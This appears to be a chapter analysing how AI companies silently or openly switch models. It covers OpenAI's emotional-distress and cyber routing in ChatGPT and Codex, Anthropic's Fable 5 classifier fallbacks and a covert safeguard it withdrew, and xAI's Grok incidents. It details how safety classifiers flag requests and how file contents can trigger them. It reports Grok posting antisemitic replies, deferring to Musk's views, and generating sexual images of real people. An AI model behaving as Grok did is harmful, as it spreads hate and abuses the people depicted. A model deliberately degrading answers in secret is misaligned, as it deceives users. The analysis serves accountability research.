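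In October OpenAI said that it would send these parts of a conversation to GPT-5 Instant, a fast model, if the user had selected Auto or a model without reasoning. This replaced the plan it had announced in September, which was to send them to a reasoning model. OpenAI wanted people to get helpful responses more quickly, and said that mental health experts had guided the changes.

### Protecting users and letting them choose

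The case for switching models is that a person in crisis may prefer the model that is worse for them. GPT-4o was known to be sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, and OpenAI withdrew one version in spring 2025 for this reason. On the system card's sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052. If someone writes that their family would be better off without them, agreement is dangerous, and few people in that state will switch to a model that agrees less.

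But a lower sycophancy score does not show that people in distress do better after a switch. In the same system card, OpenAI said that emotional dependency and distress were particularly hard to measure and its evaluations still needed work. OpenAI introduced the routing less than two months later. That may have been the right decision, since waiting also had risks, but the company had little evidence to offer the users who objected.

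Those users wanted to decide for themselves. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* found that they could not turn off the routing, and it was unclear when a switch had happened. One user wrote that adults should be able to choose a model that suited their work and their tolerance for risk, and called the menu "basically UI theater". *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that many experts and users welcomed the safeguards, while others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children.

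Users wanted to know which model had answered and to choose it, and only the second demand conflicts with the safeguard. OpenAI could have switched models and said so in a line under the reply. Two objections to such a line are not very convincing, because ChatGPT would give the same information to anyone who asked. One is that a person in distress might read the line as a rebuff, and the other is that it would help people work out how to avoid the filter.

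Paying subscribers also felt they had not received what they paid for. That claim would be hard to win, because Pandit and colleagues found that ChatGPT's terms let OpenAI change the service without notice. A subscriber could reply that OpenAI had not changed the service. It still listed GPT-4o in the menu, but used another model to answer some messages sent to GPT-4o.

### GPT-5.2 in the Codex logs

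In February 2026 the same thing happened to programmers using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where users choose a model by name. They were better able to prove it. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework. A model with that rating may be able to automate attacks on reasonably well-defended systems. The skills it needs to find and repair security holes are also useful to attackers.

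OpenAI therefore added two safety filters, which it describes in the model's system card. A quick classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity and passes it to a slower monitor, which judges how dangerous it is. OpenAI could then send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

OpenAI set the filters to catch as much as possible and accepted that they would make mistakes. It tested the slower monitor on deliberately difficult examples, such as borderline requests and attacks that had fooled an earlier version. The monitor caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have caught. But only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged, and about one in four of the model responses it flagged, belonged in a high-risk category.

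Everyday requests are easier to judge than these examples, but far fewer of them are dangerous, which alone can make most flags false alarms. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 80% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 80 dangerous ones and about 500 harmless ones, so about 86% of the flagged requests would be harmless. These figures are invented, but they show why a company that switches models after a flag should expect to switch them mostly for people who have done nothing wrong.

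On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that developers doing security work "may be impacted by these mitigations". It did not mention that developers could be switched to an older model. That information was in the system card, which a programmer has little reason to read before starting work.

On 12 February a subscriber noticed that Codex had become much slower during the afternoon and had a "very different feeling". In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the subscriber describes turning on detailed logging, which showed the record that OpenAI's server returns after each response. The record's model field read "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", although the subscriber had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex.

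The log is much better evidence of a switch than a change of tone or speed. On launch day, another user had found GPT-5.3-Codex about three times slower than the previous version and could not tell whether heavy demand was the cause. The log is also better evidence than the model's answer when asked, because the name came from the server's record. The log did not include a reason for the switch, but the subscriber found a likely one in a post on X. Others on the forum said that a bug had flagged people by mistake and that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it. The subscriber later wrote that the switching had returned, even after they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

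OpenAI's remedies came after the complaints. According to what appears to be a company notice in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users could regain access by verifying their identity, and OpenAI planned to add notifications about the switch throughout Codex. By April, according to Vaughan, Codex did show a notification, and the model field still named the model that had answered. After repeated flags, OpenAI could temporarily send all of a user's requests to GPT-5.2, including those unrelated to security.

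The filter continued to raise false alarms. Vaughan describes one user it flagged while they were tidying up the interface of their own program, and another it flagged for work on a machine-learning competition. OpenAI's staff thanked one of these users and said the report would help tune the classifier. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer complains that the warnings did not identify the prompt or the rule that had caused them. Ordinary business software includes logins, backups and data exports, and the developer could not tell which of these to avoid.

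OpenAI planned to be more open with companies that connect their own software to its models through its API. If it suspected misuse, their software would get an error with the code "cyber_policy". An error can stop a job halfway, but the customer knows something has happened and can decide what to do. With a silent switch, the job continues, and the older model may write code that the programmer believes came from the newer one. A company that has to record which AI tools produced its software could end up with false records. Anthropic also hands some flagged requests to another model, through a fallback built into Claude Fable 5.

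### What users can find out under GPT-6

ChatGPT's menu changed again in March 2026. The Decoder reported that it now offered "Instant", "Thinking" and, on some plans, "Pro" instead of model names. OpenAI moved Auto, the router that was meant to replace the menu, to a settings page where users had to turn it on.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the name GPT-6 covered three models when it reached ordinary chats in October 2026. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers got GPT-6 Sol, Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna, and the Pro reasoning option used GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had partly carried out its 2025 plan for a single model, since Sol handled everything from instant replies to long reasoning and the user could set the level. Two people who say they asked GPT-6 may have used different models, and would need to look up their plans in the release notes to find out.

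In Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, and in ChatGPT's Work mode, which carries out longer tasks, users pick a model by its full name. The Codex desktop app keeps a model chosen by hand, but defaults are less predictable. When OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Terra in late October, it said that one of Work's standard settings would use Terra for some subscribers and GPT-6.1 Sol for others.

OpenAI has also changed what happens after it flags a request. For GPT-5.6, the generation before GPT-6, OpenAI told Codex users when a request needed an extra safety check and gave some of them an optional button to retry it with a faster, less capable model. It promised on its help page that Codex would not "silently switch models through this control". OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a later version of that page, includes neither the retry option nor the promise.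 The promise covered only the retry button, so OpenAI may have deleted it only because the button was gone.

OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work and slow, pause or stop it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), people using ChatGPT or Codex may have to review a flagged action, while a task sent through the API stops. OpenAI's guide for API customers, *Cybersecurity checks*, adds that the company may suspend access to its most capable cybersecurity models, and that customers can appeal if they need access back before a seven-day period ends.

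OpenAI's safety systems can still "block, slow, or reroute" a request, according to the help page for Daybreak, its programme for approved security professionals. The page says users "may see" a message that their request has gone to a fallback model. This is a clear improvement on February 2026, when people had to read a log to find out, but users may not get a message for every switch.

Users also generally don't learn why a filter reacted, so they can't easily contest a mistaken flag. The October release notes don't specify which model now answers a message about suicide, or whether ChatGPT still changes models for emotional topics.

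Even an accurate model name may not show that the model treats some users differently. OpenAI has trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. If two people asked Astra the same question, it could answer one and refuse the other, and the model field would be identical for both. Moving safeguards into the model avoids the complaint about substitution but also removes the clue that exposed the Codex switch.

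Some users have reported switches that OpenAI's published rules do not obviously explain. In *Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's forum about a "silent model downgrade", a Plus subscriber who had selected GPT-5.6 Thinking found a smaller model, GPT-5.5 mini, named in the response's technical details. A Pro subscriber reported that the Thinking model worked normally but requests for the Pro model went to the mini. Nobody from OpenAI replied in the thread. A usage limit, a safety flag or a bug could have caused these switches, and the users' records do not show which. The records are also accurate only if OpenAI's servers report the model correctly, so researchers have begun to develop audits that test which model a service is actually running.

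## Claude Fable 5: a filter passes the request to another model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released a new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, who mainly use it to protect important software. Claude Fable 5, the version for everyone else, has extra safety filters that check users' requests. When a filter flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. OpenAI had also switched models after a safety flag, but Anthropic promised from the first day to tell users about every switch. Anthropic ran one other safeguard without telling the users it affected, and gave that up within two days.

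### What the filters look for

In its launch announcement, Anthropic named the subjects that set off the filters: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's output to train a competitor). Like OpenAI with Codex, Anthropic worried about cyberattacks. It also feared that Fable's knowledge of biology could help someone develop a weapon.

Anthropic deliberately made the filters too broad because building more precise ones would have delayed the release. As a result, Opus at first answered nearly every biology question, even harmless ones. Anthropic estimated that fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to Opus.

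### What users and developers see

In Anthropic's own apps, the switch is automatic. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice and a label on the response names the model that answered. The model menu then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. The user can change it back, but the flagged message stays in the conversation and may set off the filter again.

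When a filter blocks a request in a product that another company has built on Fable, no other model answers it by default. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the developer's software instead receives a response with the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a short explanation. Technically the request has succeeded, so a monitoring tool that only counts errors will miss the refusal.

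Developers who want Opus to answer when a filter stops a request have to ask for it. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide from launch day, warns that no single setting covers a whole account. Every request needs the instruction, including those sent by a retry button or by a sub-agent, a helper that handles part of a larger job. If a filter stops one sub-agent, only that one moves to Opus, so the finished work may come from both models.

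Two models can write parts of the same answer. If the filter triggers while Fable's reply is already appearing on the screen, Opus can continue the unfinished text. The record sent to the developer marks where Opus took over. For about the next hour, messages in the conversation may go straight to Opus without this marker, so the developer has to check the model name in the record.

An operator can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or list up to three models itself. Anthropic's choice depends on the subject of the request and can change, so the operator may not know beforehand which model will answer its customers. An operator that makes its own list can test those models first, but it takes on more responsibility for the result.

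If the pharmacy in the earlier example had built its assistant on Fable, the pharmacy or its software firm would receive the record of a switch. The parent would learn of the switch only if the app displayed it, because Anthropic's notice appears only in Anthropic's apps.

### A block caused by a handout

The filters check everything the model reads, including saved memory, files, web search results and material from connected services. A user can therefore trigger a fallback without typing anything about a restricted subject.

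Kaplan (2026), in *A PDF Picked My Model*, tested this in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Kaplan selected Fable, gave it a one-page, undergraduate-level handout on laboratory methods, and typed a request for a summary of under 120 words that left out detailed lab procedures. The model had to read the handout to summarise it, so the filter could check the biology in it. Opus wrote the summary. Kaplan then put the same material on a web page and asked Claude Code to fetch and summarise it, and Opus answered again.

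Kaplan works for Origin, a company that sells software for monitoring such switches, and chose the material because it was likely to trigger one. The test doesn't measure how often people trigger a switch without trying, but Anthropic's help page confirms the mechanism. Kaplan published in late July, when the filter still caught almost all biology, so a similar handout might get through today.

Claude Code did display a small note about the switch. Kaplan's better complaint is about people who aren't at the screen. A manager wondering why one team's work has got worse, or an auditor asking which model made a particular decision, needs a record that the organisation may not have kept.

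Users can know that a switch happened without knowing what caused it. Someone who has given Claude a dozen files may not be able to guess which one triggered the filter. The refusal that developers receive includes a category and a general explanation, but no field identifying the passage that triggered the filter.

### The safeguard that users could not see

Page 13 of Anthropic's 319-page system card for the two models described a safeguard that the launch announcement had not mentioned, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The safeguard applied to requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models or designing chips for them.

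*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage that Anthropic has since replaced. According to that passage, the safeguard would "not be visible to the user", and Fable would "not fall back to a different model". Fable would still answer, but less well. Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, or using a version with a small amount of extra training. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) also quotes an assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests", which is hard to reconcile with the rest.

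According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic imposed the restriction because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the ban would not stop the companies most willing to break it.

That explains why Anthropic wanted to limit Fable's help, but not why it wanted to do so secretly. Anthropic explained the secrecy later, in a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said that a hidden one could be narrower, allowing an earlier release and catching very few harmless requests by mistake.

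Researchers objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said that "secret sabotage" would strengthen the claim that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research. He argued that the frontier would keep moving and Anthropic would gain power over everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical researchers whose projects involve building AI.

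Howard and Neyshabur's objection would also apply to an open refusal. Lambert also objected to the secrecy, which was the part Anthropic changed. On 10 June the company apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests about frontier AI development would now go openly to Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason. Anthropic revised the system card the next day and listed the change in its changelog.

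Willison was glad the restriction was now visible but wanted Anthropic to drop it. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi called the restriction legitimate even if the motive was partly commercial, but agreed that hiding it had been a serious mistake.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had no other company to blame. It had intended the answers to be weaker, and it apologised for that decision rather than claiming that the safeguard had malfunctioned.

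### Which switches were silent at launch

Some later accounts get this wrong. Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026) describes Claude's apps as switching flagged requests to Opus 4.8 without telling the user, until public anger made Anthropic stop. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* also reports that Fable would "quietly reroute requests to a lesser model".

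Both accounts treat two separate safeguards as one. Anthropic promised in its launch announcement that users would be told whenever Opus answered. The original system card contrasted this with the safeguard for frontier AI development, which was invisible and involved no other model. When Anthropic reversed its decision, it said the new version would work the same way as the filters for cybersecurity and biology.

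| Subject of the flagged request | In Anthropic's apps at launch | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Opus 4.8 answers and the user sees a notice | No change |
| Frontier AI development | Fable 5 gives weaker help and the user sees nothing | Opus 4.8 answers and the user sees a notice |

None of the safeguards was designed to switch models silently. Company documents can't prove that every notice appeared on every screen. However, help text that Constellation Research quoted after the launch describes the same notice and label, and Kaplan saw a note in July.

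In one case, nothing in a streamed reply marked the retry: when the filter acted before any of the reply had appeared. The launch-day guide called such a retry "invisible", though the final record still named Opus. This could happen only to developers who had turned the fallback on.

### Arguments for and against telling users

A hidden safeguard gives users reason to doubt even the answers it did not change. Suppose that 2% of Fable's answers are poor for ordinary reasons. In a million requests, users would get 20,000 of these poor answers, plus about 300 that Anthropic had weakened on purpose. Fewer than one in 60 of the poor answers would be deliberate, but users could not tell which ones. The share would be higher among AI researchers, who send most of the requests that the safeguard was designed to detect.

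A researcher who gets a refusal can use another model or write the code without help, but one who gets a deliberately weak training program may spend weeks on it and conclude that the method doesn't work. The weakening could also have unintended effects. According to the system card, early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. Anthropic did not release those versions, but if a later one had developed the same fault, users would have had no reason to suspect a safeguard.

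Visible filters also improve because Anthropic asks users to report mistaken blocks and uses the reports to narrow the filters. Users can't report a block they don't know about, so only Anthropic could have checked its claim that the hidden safeguard made very few mistakes.

Anthropic's argument about precision is the best counterargument, and the reversal did have a drawback. In its apology, the company warned that users might see more false positives. If a visible filter had to be ten times as broad as the hidden one (an invented factor), it would affect 3,000 requests in a million instead of 300. But those users would know what had happened and would still have an answer from a capable model.

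Secrecy might also have wasted a rival's time, whereas a rival who is refused can go straight to another company's model. But Anthropic had described the safeguard in the public system card, so a serious competitor would probably read about it and learn to distrust Fable's help. The secrecy was most likely to fool people who hadn't read the card, such as graduate students, whom Anthropic had the least reason to stop.

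Anthropic was also open about its biology filter from the start, although a biological weapon is a far worse outcome than a faster competitor. It could reply that it had spent longer making that filter robust, which fits its explanation that it was short of time. But it could have used a cruder, visible filter from the beginning, as it agreed to do a day later.

A company can disclose that a filter acted without revealing everything about the filter. Developers now learn the broad category of a block but not the exact rule, which reveals less to someone testing the filter than the rule itself would. Knowing when a filter has acted is close to essential for business customers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes the safeguards as a control that customers depend on but don't operate.

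### False positives, and a model that seemed to get worse

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models, after learning of a report about a weakness in Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it suspended the models for everyone. It restored Fable on 1 July with a stricter filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that the new filter would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

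Many users decided that the model itself had got worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recounts that an outside benchmarking company found the cause within a day. The model had not changed, but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus. Even when a notice explains a single answer, people can still misunderstand why their work has been going badly for a week.

Anthropic's tests from June, before the stricter filter, show how much a fallback can lower a model's score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks that a model completes by typing commands, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. A filter had interrupted 20.9% of Fable's attempts, and Opus had finished them. If those attempts had been typical, Fable should have lost about a fifth of Mythos's 5.3-point lead over Opus, or 1.1 points, but it lost 3.7. The filter may have interrupted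 most often on tasks where Mythos had the largest advantage over Opus, although with so few tasks some of the difference could be chance.

The result also means that a score published under Fable's name is partly a score for Opus. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it published the scores of Fable and Mythos side by side. In a footnote, it attributed the 5.1-point gap on this test to the safeguards.

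The filter made its strangest mistakes on biology. The software engineer Addy Osmani reported that it had passed Opus the question "What is a cell?", a request for help with nicotine withdrawal, and a question about Fable's favourite lobe-finned fish. Osmani thought the export-control review had made the filter so sensitive. But Anthropic says it had blocked almost all biology requests since launch, and that the filter it tightened in July was the one for cybersecurity.

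In August Anthropic rewrote the rules it uses to train the biology classifier and described harmless uses in detail. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests, but Anthropic did not say how many of the remaining fallbacks were mistakes. People asking about symptoms or studying for an exam should now rarely see a switch. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, now Opus 5, so Anthropic does not recommend Fable for professional biology or drug development.

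### The off switch, the bill and Fable 5.2

Users can turn off automatic switching in the settings. The filter stays on, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model. Someone who needs every answer to come from the same model is better off with a pause than with an answer from another model, even if that answer is labelled.

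When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic didn't charge developers for a request that a filter stopped before any output. By September, it was charging for such blocks if they concerned biology, distillation or frontier AI development, but not cybersecurity. Anthropic said that this would disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that it had chosen the categories with the fewest false positives. Developers still have to pay when a filter in one of these categories blocks their request by mistake. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text), a blocked request with 100,000 tokens of biology files would cost $1 before any discount for stored text. If Opus then answers, Anthropic charges for that separately.

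Anthropic's help page has no procedure for appealing against a particular block. Users can send feedback, which may improve the filter later but doesn't get them Fable's answer. Organisations can also apply to verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which give approved members access with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic has extended the same design to other models, such as Opus 5.5, which passes some biology requests to Opus 5. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic promises that "all fallbacks are transparent", with a notice and a label. It also says it is factoring in "account trust signals" as it refines the filters, so two people who send the same request may get different models.

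Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, still has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's expanded verification programmes, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The help page on switching models lists Fable 5 and 5.1 but not 5.2. Fable 5.2 probably has the same notice, label and off switch, since Anthropic has used them for every other model that its help pages describe as having a fallback.

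## Grok: a company blames instructions and code outside the model

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and it has its own account on X, Musk's social network. PolitiFact explains that users tag @grok with questions like "is this real?" and Grok replies in a public post. In May 2025 the account began raising a racist conspiracy theory in replies about other subjects, and in July it praised Hitler. Both times xAI blamed the instructions given to the model rather than the model itself. But xAI controlled the instructions too, so tracing the fault to them could help the company prevent a repeat but would not make anyone else responsible for the posts.

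### The unauthorised change in May

On 14 May a baseball podcast's X account asked Grok for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson. The reply brought up "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), Grok kept returning to the subject for a few hours.

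The next day xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change told Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that the change had circumvented its code review.

This explanation fits what users saw, because a system prompt accompanies every message and an instruction in it can affect even an answer about baseball. A model that had only learned the claim in training would probably repeat it when someone asked about South Africa.

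Outsiders could check little more than that. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that xAI disclosed neither the new text nor its author. Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic of white genocide, but chatbots are unreliable sources on their own instructions. It is also unclear how much of Grok's behaviour the change explains. That month Grok wrote that it was sceptical that six million Jews had died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the same change was the cause.

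xAI had given a similar explanation in February, after users discovered that a changed prompt kept Grok from naming Musk as a spreader of misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote that an employee had made that change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

After the May incident, xAI promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok around the clock. It also published Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) called this a first for a leading AI company, although Anthropic was already publishing prompts for Claude.

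### Old instructions return in July

On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. Four days later Grok was posting antisemitic replies and calling itself "MechaHitler". Sixteen members of Congress from both parties later wrote that the chatbot had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that prepares what the model receives. The update accidentally added a set of old instructions that xAI had stopped using. xAI stressed that this code was independent of the underlying language model. It named three instructions as the main culprits:

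- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- Grok should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", and avoid repeating what the post already says.

When somebody tagged Grok in a conversation, the model also received earlier posts from it. If one of those posts was antisemitic, the first instruction encouraged the model to cause offence, the second told it to match the post's tone, and the third encouraged it to be entertaining. xAI said that Grok had therefore prioritised fitting in with earlier posts over responding responsibly or refusing. Like the leaflet in the pharmacy example, other people's posts were material for the answer, and nothing in the stack checked whether they were suitable.

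The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI said it had noticed the bad replies that morning, which would mean it left the bot running for at least three hours after noticing them.

### What the explanation establishes about cause

xAI says it found the three instructions through "ablations", which means removing parts of a system to see whether its behaviour changes. If the antisemitic replies stopped when xAI removed these lines and changed nothing else, the lines were a cause. That is better evidence than most companies offer after a bad answer.

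An experiment that varies only the instructions can't show what the model contributed. xAI did not report giving the same instructions and posts to several other models. If those models had all praised Hitler, the instructions would seem to explain nearly all of Grok's behavior, but if they had been rude without being antisemitic, Grok's training would seem much more to blame. None of the three lines of instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, and a person asked to be blunt and engaging can still decline to join in with a Nazi. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models first learn from unfiltered online text and do not precisely understand their system prompts. He said the changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic material.

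xAI's first statement, on 9 July, had also pointed to other parts of the stack. CBS News quotes it as saying that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", and that feedback from users helped it update the model "where training could be improved". The first remark suggests that on 8 July there was either no safety filter between the model and the public or one that did not work. Musk gave another explanation the same day, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". All of these could be true at once. The old instructions may have set off the replies, the model may have been too willing to follow them, and a filter could have stopped the worst of the results.

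### What outsiders could check

The published prompts seemed at first to let other people test xAI's explanation. By 6 July, xAI had instructed Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the new instructions also told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness later that day, and anyone following the published prompts would have suspected that line first.

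xAI's later statement blamed different text. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of the published prompts for the sentence about offending politically correct people and found that it had never been there. The instructions xAI considered decisive were therefore ones that outsiders could not have read before the company quoted them. Willison suggested that xAI's software should publish every new prompt automatically, because the manual process was "clearly not adequate".

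Published prompts still have some value. The New York Times tested Grok under successive versions of its prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the updates up to 11 July had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions. Grok still leaned left on social subjects such as abortion. These results support xAI's claim that a few lines of instruction can change Grok's answers substantially, but they also show that the effect has limits, which makes it harder to leave the model out of the explanation.

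Days later, xAI explained two faults in a new model, Grok 4, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Neither fault came from an instruction, and a reader with the complete prompt could not have predicted either. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 had none, so it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, a product of the public reaction to the earlier failure. When asked for its opinion on a subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's views. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* found nothing in the official prompt that told it to do so. Willison thought the most likely explanation was that the model could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner.

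### One company behind every component

Even if xAI's account of July is entirely correct, blaming the code instead of the model only shifts the fault from one xAI team to another. The company trained the model, wrote the old instructions, kept them in its code, released the update and ran the account that published the replies. In the Tessa case, finding the faulty component could have helped NEDA and Cass settle their dispute, because they were separate organizations.

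Blaming an employee, as xAI did in May, is a stronger defence than blaming code, because a person who knowingly avoids a review deserves some of the blame. But the company designed the review, which one person was apparently able to get around at three in the morning. This was also the second time in three months that xAI had blamed an employee.

Users' posts don't shift much responsibility away from xAI either. Some people deliberately provoked Grok, and they can be held responsible for what they wrote. But xAI built a bot to reply to strangers on a social network, so it had to expect hateful posts among its inputs. Engadget also reports that some replies contained Nazi references nobody had asked for.

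Finding the fault still matters because it can help prevent another one. In May xAI promised to control changes that employees made to the prompt. In July the unwanted instructions arrived through a code update, which a check on the prompt alone could have missed. In the US Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), the members of Congress asked which checks xAI had introduced after May, and whether its tests before either update had shown signs of antisemitism. If the tests had shown such signs, blame would be much easier to assign, since xAI would have released the update despite a warning.

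### Did xAI keep publishing its prompts?

xAI said in July that it had removed the old code, restructured the system to prevent further abuse and published the new prompt. It had already promised in May to update the published prompts regularly, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a safety organisation's comparison of AI companies. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that xAI was regularly releasing the full text for its Grok products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed nothing comparable for their leading systems.

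That is a good record by the industry's standards, but the July incident shows that outsiders can't easily confirm that a published prompt is the "full text". The updates may also have stopped. In late May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automatic listing of the GitHub project, showed the last change as six months old. If the listing is right, xAI published no new prompt in January 2026, when X announced new restrictions on Grok's images. The restrictions might have been filters, which the project doesn't cover, so the gap doesn't prove that xAI withheld a prompt, but nobody can use the project to check what changed.

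### Campact and the Grok account

By then a German court had held xAI responsible for one of Grok's posts without asking which component had failed. On 6 August 2025 @grok replied to a user with a list of German institutions described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, a political campaigning association, with the claim that it got a "high share" of its money from federal funds. The post cited a television news programme and parliamentary reports. Campact says it receives no state money, directly or indirectly, and it asked the Hamburg Regional Court for an injunction.

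The court granted one on 23 September, in case 324 O 461/25, without an oral hearing. The post was still online at the time. Like Google in the Munich case, xAI had to prove that the damaging claim was true. The court gave it the chance to respond, but it submitted nothing on this point. Each breach of the order can cost xAI up to €250,000.

In three short paragraphs on AI, LG Hamburg (2025) first held that using AI to write the post made no difference to whether it was unlawful. The judges also held that X users could still take a statement as fact when it came from the Grok account. They reasoned that users would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts. Finally, they held that xAI had to answer for the posts because it operated the account. By presenting the statements there, it had "at any rate" adopted them as its own.

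The words "at any rate" leave open whether a chatbot's statement belongs to its maker from the start. The court needed only the long-standing German rule that people are responsible for somebody else's statement if they adopt it. The ruling is therefore narrower than the later Munich decision on Google's search summaries. Like a newspaper, an account on a social network has an identifiable operator and a public audience. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* observes that the court could apply ordinary press law because the statement had been published. A false answer in a private chat with Grok would need a different argument, at least until the user passed it on.

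The order is also a weak precedent because xAI did not argue the point. It could have claimed, for example, that its AI was summarising what others had written, as Google did in Munich, and the judges would then have had to say more. heise's *LG Hamburg* reported that xAI could still challenge the injunction and that full proceedings were pending. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, an overview of the case as of April 2026, lists no later decision.

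### The images of early 2026

On 29 December 2025 xAI launched a feature that let users edit pictures by describing the change they wanted. People on X soon used it to undress real women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more.

This time X blamed the users. In a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), it warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. A user who asks for such a picture of a child deserves blame, but uploading involves a picture that already exists, and here Grok made it from an innocent photograph. By 15 January X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok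 account from creating intimate images of people. If these measures worked, X could have prevented many of the pictures whatever users typed. The Hamm court reasoned similarly about Aesthetify's chatbot.

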